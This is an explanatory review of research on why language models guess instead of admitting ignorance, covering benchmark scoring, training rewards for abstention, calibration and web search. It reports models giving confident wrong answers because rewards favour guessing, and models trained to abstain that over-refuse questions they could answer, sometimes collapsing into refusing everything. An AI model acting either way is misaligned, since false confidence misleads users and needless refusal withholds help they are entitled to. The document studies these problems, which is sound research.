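In the first part of the experiment, the questions didn't mention scoring. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. If not, it abstained.

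The table compares the models with and without this check. Each model's wrong-answer rate is its accuracy minus its published score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, so rounding could shift the rate by about a point.

| | Right: without → with the check | Wrong: without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
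| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Claude. But it also withheld some right answers, which lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

In the second part, each question included the amount of credit for abstaining. The table gives the scores on the equivalent scale with penalties.

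| | Penalty 0: without → with the check | Penalty 1: without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check now improved every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, the question included an instruction never to abstain, so the model used the second step to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains in that column therefore don't come from abstaining.

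Much of the change in the other column comes from the penalty, whether or not the question states it. When the researchers scored the first set of answers with a penalty of 1, the check also raised every score, for example from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22, because the models could take the penalty into account.

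All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were below zero, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question.

Other tests of stated rules have had mixed results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes one study in which leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though their choices didn't maximise their score, and another in which abstention hardly changed. In a third study, models responded much more strongly to a reward for abstaining than to a mathematically equivalent penalty for errors. The wording of an open rubric may therefore affect the result, although a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues suggested that both wordings work about equally well.

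Real users seldom state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could follow open rubrics perfectly and still guess in an ordinary conversation, where it has to judge how much a wrong answer would matter. An invented meaning for an acronym may do little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. That ranking is compatible with any penalty above zero for wrong answers, so a model can't work out from it how confident it should be before answering.

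### Does training models to reason reduce abstention?

Developers often use correctness rewards to teach models to reason through maths, science and programming problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on how often models decline to answer. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 maths problems, all of which had solutions. Refusing to answer and answering incorrectly both earned a reward of 0. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

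The researchers then gave the models questions that nobody could answer, such as word problems with a necessary number missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one test set before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three test sets, refusal rates after training were 2% or less in nine of the twelve cases. One set contained factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, so the effect wasn't limited to maths.

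The models may partly have learned to expect a solution because every training problem had one. When Shi and colleagues made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded refusals on those, three of the four models refused most of the unanswerable test questions.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models and questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some with missing details and others with false assumptions or no known answer. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

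After reasoning training, two open models abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. Both had learned from examples of written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't directly test accuracy rewards. Tülu 3, a family of models, provides better evidence because its developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, except on questions with missing context. It then got worse in the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

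When Kirichenko and colleagues let a model called s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more problems but didn't abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often included doubts, but the model gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

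These studies mainly cover questions that have no answer, while a question about a rare subject usually has an answer that the model can't recall. A model could handle one kind well and the other badly. Reasoning training also doesn't always lead to guessing. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, but only GPT-5-mini often abstained on SimpleQA.

### Do leaderboards cause the guessing?

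Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for benchmark scores when they choose a model's data, design and training methods. If so, tests that reward guessing would lead developers to build models that guess.

The evidence is strongest for rewards used directly in training, because researchers have changed the reward and seen models stop abstaining, but those experiments used small open models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) says that training on checkable answers usually uses a reward of 1 or 0, and that companies haven't documented the reward functions of their leading reasoning models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far those models' training discouraged abstention.

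The claim that public leaderboards influence developers' choices is an argument from incentives, and nobody has measured the effect. The SimpleQA experiment shows why a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the consistency check, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected such a method for this reason.

Models that face the same leaderboards also behave very differently. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 and as low as 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. So developers can evidently resist building models that guess, even though benchmarks may encourage all of them to do so.

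Guessing has other causes too. In the *KARL* experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced abstention to zero without any reward. Better scoring would remove one reason to keep a model that guesses, but a developer would still have to change the training that made it guess.

### Have the tests changed?

The clearest changes are in tests of factual recall. AA-Omniscience, launched in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and Anthropic used the same kind of net score in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The ten benchmarks in the survey show less sign of change. Kalai and colleagues' April 2026 version still lists only WildBench as an exception, although it relies on leaderboards they checked in June 2025.

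SimpleQA has a successor with a different headline score. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, corrected faulty answers, removed repeated questions and kept 1,000 in all. They rank models by an F1 score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions:

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Other developers have adopted the same test and score. One example is *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, which describes abstention under F1 as "neither free nor fatal".

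Applied to the original SimpleQA results, this formula gives GPT-5-mini 23.4% and o4-mini 20.9%, so GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors, ranks first. But the formula still rewards many guesses. A guess with probability *p* of being right adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, on average, 2 × *p* to the top, so it raises the expected score whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score when the test came out, 55.6%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. The threshold is lower for models with lower scores, and a model that scores 20% gains from any guess with more than a 10% chance.

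## Can a model be trained to admit ignorance, and at what cost?

Penalties that discourage guessing on a test can also discourage it in training. Since 2025, researchers have used them to make small open models abstain much more often. The models usually lose some right answers too, and in several experiments they ended up refusing nearly every question.

### A reward with three levels

When Wei and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, their models almost stopped abstaining. The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, as on a test with a penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when *p*, the probability of being right, is above 50%.

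The new reward changes the result for the earlier group of eight replies about an obscure researcher's birthday:

| Reply | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 | 1 | +1.89 | +1.89 |
| Wrong date | 3 | −1 | −1.13 | −3.40 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | +0.38 | +1.51 |

With the accuracy reward, the four dates had a combined advantage of +1.51 and the abstentions −1.51. Now the signs are reversed, so the update makes the model more likely to abstain. Groups with no right date had no effect on the model before, but now they also make it more likely to abstain.

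Wei and colleagues trained two models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. These are the averages when the models had no documents to consult:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

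Per 100 questions, Llama gave about 1 fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong ones, while Qwen gave 4 fewer right answers and almost 49 fewer wrong ones. Most abstentions were also appropriate. In a version of the test that supplied documents, Llama abstained on 24% of all questions, but on 84.5% of a subset that almost no method could answer.

Giving Llama 0.5 points for an abstention instead of 0 made it more cautious, but this was a poor trade. It removed another 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but also removed 6.1 right ones.

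### Turning up the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied this reward more widely. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If abstaining earns *r*, answering has the higher expected score when *p*, the chance of being right, is above (1 + *r*) / 2. The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

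| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3% after, but part of that drop came from adding the fifth option. With the option and no training, Qwen answered 27.3% of questions wrong and 65.4% right. Compared with that, training removed 17 wrong answers per 100 questions and about 17 right ones.

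Qwen abstained more often on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, giving up 62% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. But losing one right answer for each wrong answer avoided is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each of these figures could easily be off by several points.

### Why training can collapse into constant abstention

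Granite's behaviour looks irrational, because some of its answers must have had a better than 65% chance of being right, and it should have kept giving those. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) explains how training can produce this behaviour even when the reward is sensible.

Bottman and Oblomkov's formula for the push towards answering contains the factor *h* × (1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability that the model answers. Che and colleagues' analysis depends on the same factor. The factor is 0.25 when *h* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *h* is 0.001, which makes the push about 250 times weaker. A model that has almost stopped answering rarely earns the reward for a correct answer, so training does little to make it start again, even on questions it would get right.

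The usual penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour can't be relied on to pull the model back, because that pull contains the same factor, *h* × (1 − *h*), and so fades along with the push from the reward.

A model also declines to answer questions it knows because different questions share the same parameters. If most training questions are too hard for the model, training lowers its general inclination to answer, even on easy questions. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own parameters, the model would learn to answer roughly the right questions.

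In their analysis, a collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every training question would score worse on average than abstaining on all of them.
- The model decides whether to answer different questions through a shared signal with a limited range.
- Abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards or punishes.

The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward rises steadily towards 0 as the model makes fewer mistakes, which looks like improvement.

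Che and colleagues then produced a collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model could still produce the answers, and was right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to reply. In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop attempting the easy ones.

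A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, then mostly recovered.

The first condition fits the results for Granite and Qwen. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the exam questions right when it had to answer, so answering everything would earn 0.468 − 0.532, or about −0.06. Granite abstained on most or all questions when abstaining earned more than this (0 or 0.3), and rarely abstained when it earned less (−0.25 or −0.5). Qwen would have earned 0.35 by answering everything, more than any of the four rewards for abstaining, and it didn't collapse. All eight results agree with the theory, but two models are too few to confirm it.

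The first condition is a serious problem for rare subjects. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance about obscure people would naturally train it on questions about them, and most of its answers would be wrong. Che and colleagues point out that nearly all the models tested on the original AA-Omniscience had negative net scores, so training on similar questions with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer could push them towards declining to answer.

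Larger penalties may not work as intended either. A 9-point penalty should teach the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when seven of eight replies are abstentions, the one answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Once the model rarely answers, a 9-point penalty therefore has the same effect as a 1-point penalty, and the threshold drops to 50%.

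### Scoring a stated probability

Che and colleagues propose training a model without the option to abstain, so it can't learn to stay silent. The model has to answer every question and report how likely the answer is to be right, and training scores both. After training, software withholds any answer whose reported probability is below a chosen threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with a reward of this kind. It uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts:

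reward = *Y* − (*q* − *Y*)²

*Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the probability that the model states. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is never positive. The model's average score is therefore highest when *q* equals *p*, and any higher or lower *q* reduces it by the square of the difference. For a birthday guess with a 5% chance of being right, the average score is 0.0025 if the model states 5% and about −0.81 if it states 95%.

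If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This wouldn't be true of the Brier score alone, because a model that was honestly 30% sure would lose 0.21 points on average, while one that deliberately gave a false answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing.

On very hard questions, raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 5% still adds only 0.0025 to the expected reward, so training does little to encourage attempts. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. If correctness has twice the weight, the same improvement adds 0.0525.

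Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with accompanying paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. They compared their reward with one that scored only accuracy. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Accuracy reward | With the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of question: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
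| Familiar kind of question: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other question sets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Training the model to state its confidence honestly barely reduced its accuracy, but the benefit carried over only partly to other question sets. On those sets, which include the obscure facts of SimpleQA, its stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. On the familiar questions, discussing its uncertainty lengthened its replies from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving out that discussion cut the length to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error to 0.09. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

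In Che and colleagues' own test of this approach, the 1.5-billion-parameter model first cleared the threshold on 47% of the questions it knew well, and by the end on 78% to 81%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98%. But these figures come from a small detector that read confidence from the model's internal state. The researchers didn't test whether a model could learn to express the same confidence in words. They also built the training mixtures to trigger a collapse, so the experiments show that one can happen but don't measure how often it does in commercial training.

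### Fitting the reward to what the model knows

Other researchers keep abstention in training and adjust its reward for each question. In *KARL*, Gao and colleagues give abstentions 1 point if no reply in the group is right. If any reply is right, they assume that the model can answer the question, so abstentions lose 1 point, just like wrong answers.

The three-level reward caused what the KARL paper calls an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on these groups favours abstaining. In one setting, Llama soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model is rewarded only for accuracy on half of the questions, which keeps it answering. In the second, the adjusted reward applies to all questions.

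The table gives the results on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, as percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Three-level reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

With KARL, both models gave more right answers than before training and far fewer wrong ones. But they gave more wrong answers than with the three-level reward, because KARL makes an attempt worthwhile at a lower chance of being right. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight are attempts, each with a 20% chance of being right. At least one is right 79% of the time, so an abstention as the eighth reply earns −0.58 on average, while another attempt earns −0.60. Attempting and abstaining therefore earn about the same when the chance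 of being right is around 20%, compared with 50% for the three-level reward.

Which method is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, KARL scores higher with Llama (26.0 to 23.4), and the three-level reward scores higher with Qwen (6.8 to 2.1). If each wrong answer cancels three right answers, the three-level reward scores higher with both models.

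*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual adjustment. It starts with the three-level reward and adds 1 − 2*s* to the advantage of each abstention, where *s* is the share of attempts in the group that were right. In the birthday example, one attempt in four was right, so each abstention's advantage rises by 0.5, from 0.38 to 0.88. If every attempt had been right, it would have fallen by 1. The method changes the advantage rather than the reward because a higher reward for abstaining would raise the group's average and weaken the signal from the few right answers.

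TIAR's benefit is small. It beat the three-level reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 question sets, accuracy hardly changed, and the results come from a single training run. AbstentionBench consists mainly of unanswerable questions, so KARL's results are better evidence about rare subjects.

### Refusing too much, and in the wrong places

Training a model to abstain on one kind of question can make it refuse other kinds that it could answer. R-Tuning, an older method, fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Llama solved 83.0% of a set of school maths problems before fine-tuning. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it refused 91.3% of the maths problems and solved 2.4%. When trained with the three-level reward instead, it solved 84.6%.

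The three-level reward did cause over-refusal on other tasks. After Gao and colleagues used it to train Llama on general factual questions, the share of biomedical questions the model answered correctly fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. With KARL, that share rose slightly, to 57.7%. On difficult reasoning tasks, the three-level reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, and the model abstained on 28.1% of them.

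Training can also fail to teach a model to abstain. This happened when Jha and colleagues trained Granite on maths problems without multiple-choice options. Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. They then tried first fine-tuning Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After that, Granite abstained on 39% of problems but solved only 35%, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

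All of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may have better signals of their own ignorance and so lose fewer right answers, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### Would users put up with it?

Wei Xing objected in The Conversation in 2025 that users would stop using an assistant that often admitted it didn't know. If so, better training methods would not make such an assistant commercially viable.

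Companies have since released models that rarely guess. Artificial Analysis measured a 4% hallucination rate for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released earlier in the year, had a rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro still led the overall ranking, four points ahead of its nearest rival.

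The ranking now gives companies some reason to reduce guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Cutting a model's hallucination rate from 50% to 4% adds 2.3 points to its index score, enough to offset a drop of 23 percentage points in accuracy.

So the strongest version of Xing's objection, that no company would dare, looks wrong, but a weaker version could still be right. Benchmark scores don't show whether users keep using a model, and a low hallucination rate on expert-level questions doesn't mean a model often says "I don't know" in everyday use. If a model gets 60% of such questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, it withholds a full answer on about 38 of every 100. Most people ask easier questions and would see far fewer abstentions.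 Many chatbots can also search the web before abstaining.

The raters only slightly disliked hedged text, and players in the trivia game soon learned to use a chatbot's doubts when these were accurate, so the drawbacks of honest doubt may be modest. An assistant that refuses questions it could have answered would probably annoy people more, but those refusals result from poor training rather than honesty.

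### Who would hear "I don't know" most often?

A model that honestly reports its ignorance will do so most often about the countries, languages and people it knows least about. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4 declined to answer about 36% of questions on popular subjects and 65% of those on obscure ones.

Without refusals, the people whom models already serve badly would get the most false answers, though Hung's audit treats refusals about poorer countries as another disadvantage for them. Suppose a model can recall 80 of 100 facts about one country and 40 of 100 about another. The scores below subtract one point for each wrong answer, on the assumption that every guess is wrong.

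| | Well-covered country | Poorly covered country |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses when it doesn't know | 60 | −20 |
| Abstains when it doesn't know | 80 | 40 |

Abstaining gives users in the poorly covered country a gain of 60 points, compared with 20 for users in the well-covered one. They still get only half as many right answers, but the model's admissions of ignorance let them see that gap.

The table is based on a model that abstains only when it has to. In practice, training may remove right answers where the model already gives few. On the hardest of Wei and colleagues' four question sets, Qwen lost 54% of its right answers after being trained to abstain, compared with 9% to 19% on the other three. Llama lost 22% on the hardest set and less than 4% on the others. The questions in the hardest set are difficult because they take several steps, not because their subjects are rare, but a similar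 loss could occur on questions about a poorly covered country. A model that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar would also withhold correct answers it could have given about that person or place.

If the model in the example lost half of its 40 right answers, it would score 20, which is still much better than −20. But if errors did little harm, so that a wrong answer subtracted only a fifth of a point, the guessing model would score 28 and be the better choice.

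A wrong answer probably does much more harm when the question is about law or medicine. Someone in Sydney who relies on an invented rule about arrest warrants may be worse off than someone who knows to ask a lawyer. But some people can't afford a lawyer, so abstaining also does more harm where other sources are scarce. The ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec supports abstaining in both cases, but it puts a right answer first, which also gives a company reason to improve what its models know about these subjects.

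Stating a probability may be fairer than refusing, because users can see the answer and decide whether to check it. This works only if the probability is accurate for the subjects they ask about, not just on average. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in every answer. It is right on 74% of questions about common subjects, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 34% of questions about rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but its answers about rare subjects are right only about half as often as it states. To detect this error, developers would have to measure calibration separately for each region, language and level of rarity.

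## Does web search close the gap?

A language model with access to search can look up a fact it can't recall instead of guessing or abstaining. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to the question, and the system adds text from them to the prompt before the model answers. The fact doesn't have to be in the model's parameters, so a single page that states it can be enough if the search finds it. In a newer type of system, called a search agent, the model itself decides whether to search, writes the query and can search again.

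Search programs find text in two main ways. Keyword methods such as BM25 look for the words in the question. Dense retrievers convert the question and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and pick the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Dense retrievers can match different wordings of the same idea.

### Obscure and popular subjects

PopQA, the classic test, has 14,000 questions about subjects that range from obscure to famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) gave models one Wikipedia paragraph per question. GPT-3 answered about 34% correctly alone and 41% with a paragraph found by Contriever, a dense retriever. The gains came mainly from obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 alone got 19%, and a far smaller model with retrieved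 text did better. On popular subjects, the paragraph made little difference or lowered accuracy.

Overall, the paragraph corrected GPT-3's answer to 17% of the questions and spoiled it for 10%. The published figures also show how much depended on whether the paragraph contained the answer:

| | Share of questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph contained the answer | 42% | 51% right | 84% right |
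| Paragraph didn't contain it | 58% | 22% right | 10% right |

Giving GPT-3 a paragraph without the answer halved its accuracy. Mallen and colleagues reduced this harm by searching only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold. Their best system of this kind reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any system that treated every question the same way.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose latest version covers tests from August 2026, gives a more recent count. Claude Haiku 4.5 used web search on 681 of 783 questions about dated facts, such as who held a post in a certain year. Searching corrected 295 answers, made 33 correct answers wrong, and left 143 wrong. It corrected about nine answers for each one it made wrong, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. However, Kale didn't choose the questions for their obscurity.

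With web search, models can correctly answer nearly all the questions on some older tests. GPT-5 with web search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own test is a harder set of conversations about law, medicine, research papers and programming. Many of them require niche information, and models are told to cite sources for their factual claims. The table gives hallucination rates.

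| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, all four fields | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, all four fields | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude, research: faulty reference | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude, research: source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, research: faulty reference | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2, research: source doesn't support the claim | 73.8% | 51.6% |

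Search mostly fixed the references, but GPT-5.2 still often cited papers that didn't support its claims. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The hallucination rates are probably higher than the share of false statements, because a true claim with an unsuitable source also counts as a hallucination.

### Pages that the search misses

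A search can miss a page that exists. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dense retrievers could find randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects from related topics, such as a church from the topic "Romanesque architecture". Each subject's opening paragraph was mixed with 799 unrelated ones, and the retriever succeeded if it ranked the right paragraph in the top 50. Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time on average, compared with about 6% by chance, though some newer retrievers did much better.

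Subjects that were hard to find tended to have similar embeddings, so a simple program could predict many of the misses. Adding background text about these subjects to the documents improved the rankings. A question that names its subject should be easier than this test, which supplied only a related topic.

Older keyword search can work better than dense retrieval for rare names. Mallen and colleagues found that BM25, a keyword method, beat Contriever, a dense retriever, on the least popular subjects. *RPDR* (2026) also reports that dense retrievers struggle with rare subjects. This weakness seems fixable, since in the same paper a dense retriever trained on suitable extra examples beat BM25 by 11.9% on a measure of its top ten results.

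A better-known namesake can also crowd out the right page. Badhe and colleagues warn that retrievers may favour well-documented subjects. A search for the novel *Choke* that left out the year could easily return only pages about Palahniuk's book. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to testing this. It included ambiguous or incomplete questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. On average, nine models withheld a direct answer to 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it. These figures don't show which Georgia ranked first in the search results, but searching didn't help the models notice the ambiguity.

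The right page may also be in another language. For *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected true and false claims about seven countries and the Arab world and translated them into eight languages. Their system searched the web in the language of the claim and used five results to judge whether it was true. About half the claims were true, so guessing would be right roughly 50% of the time.

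| Claims about | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | (English) |
| Arab countries | 52% | 75% (Arabic) |
| Pakistan | 66% | 75% (Urdu) |
| Iran | 66% | 73% (Farsi) |
| Nepal | 73% | 76% (Nepali) |
| Turkey | 69% | 67% (Turkish) |
| Cameroon | 68% | 65% (French) |
| Nigeria | 63% | 58% (Igbo) |

In English, the system did hardly better than guessing on claims about Arab countries. Searching in Arabic helped a lot, but searching in Igbo didn't help with claims about Nigeria, probably because there are few Igbo pages. Each row covers only about 100 claims, so differences of a few points mean little.

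The system also rejected many true claims. Khan and colleagues think it tended to label a claim false when the five search results didn't clearly confirm it. If so, it would be most likely to reject true claims about places with little online coverage.

### Does search narrow the gap between regions?

Models make more errors about poorer regions when they answer from memory. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieval helps by asking three models to label 600 news claims "true", "false" or "unclear". The models worked alone, then as agents that could look up Wikipedia pages, and finally with an article that covered the claim. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the models were for the Global North (here North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) than for the Global South (Africa,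 Latin America and the Middle East).

| | Alone | With Wikipedia | With the right article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 29 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Access to Wikipedia didn't noticeably narrow the gap for any of the models, and for Claude the gap doubled. When the models had the right article, the gap almost disappeared. That was an easy test, since the article contained the claim or an official check of it, but it suggests that the main obstacle is finding a suitable page rather than understanding it.

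Claude's overall accuracy also fell with Wikipedia, from 84.8% to 48.5%, because its "unclear" replies rose from 49 to 285 and Coelho and colleagues counted these as errors. Its wrong verdicts (false claims labelled true, or true claims labelled false) fell from 42 to 24, and GPT-4o's fell from 26 to 7. The wider gap for Claude may therefore mean that users in the Global South would get fewer verdicts rather than more wrong ones, but the breakdown of verdicts combines all regions, so it can't confirm this.

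These models date from 2024, and they could consult only Wikipedia. A current chatbot with full web search could do better.

### When the model doesn't search

Search can't help if the model answers from memory. Kale also asked 288 questions about facts that had changed after the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The four models used search on 87.5% to 93.9% of them. Whenever they didn't search, they got the answer wrong.

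Searching didn't guarantee a right answer either, and the best model, GPT-5, reached only 71.4% accuracy. Two annotators examined failed searches and attributed most of them to badly worded queries or poor sources, and only 7% to 16% to misuse of good evidence. A simple outside program that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results raised accuracy to between 85% and 91%. The facts tested were widely reported, so both methods would probably do worse on rare ones.

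A half-familiar name may be especially risky. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when a painting or paper was invented than when it was real but little known. They suggest that traces of a real subject in the training text make a model more likely to guess. Those traces could also stop a model from searching if its decision to search depends on the same sense of familiarity, but the test didn't examine this.

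### Why an agent still guesses when it finds nothing

If no page gives an obscure researcher's birthday, a search will still return something, perhaps a staff page, a list of papers and a profile of someone with the same name that includes a birthday. If there is a 3% chance that the profile is the researcher's, giving that date earns 0.03 points on average under binary grading, while reporting that the search found no birthday earns 0. Training with that reward therefore favours guessing after a failed search, just as it does without search.

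Web pages rarely indicate that a question has no answer, because people write about what they know. Half of the 1,188 questions in Xie and colleagues' study had no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions gave any sign that the answer was unknown or the question faulty.

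Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence was misleading, but on 89% to 99% when all of it indicated that there was no answer. The two groups contain different questions, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. Still, the low rate with misleading evidence suggests that a model could answer instead of abstaining when the only page about a rare subject is wrong.

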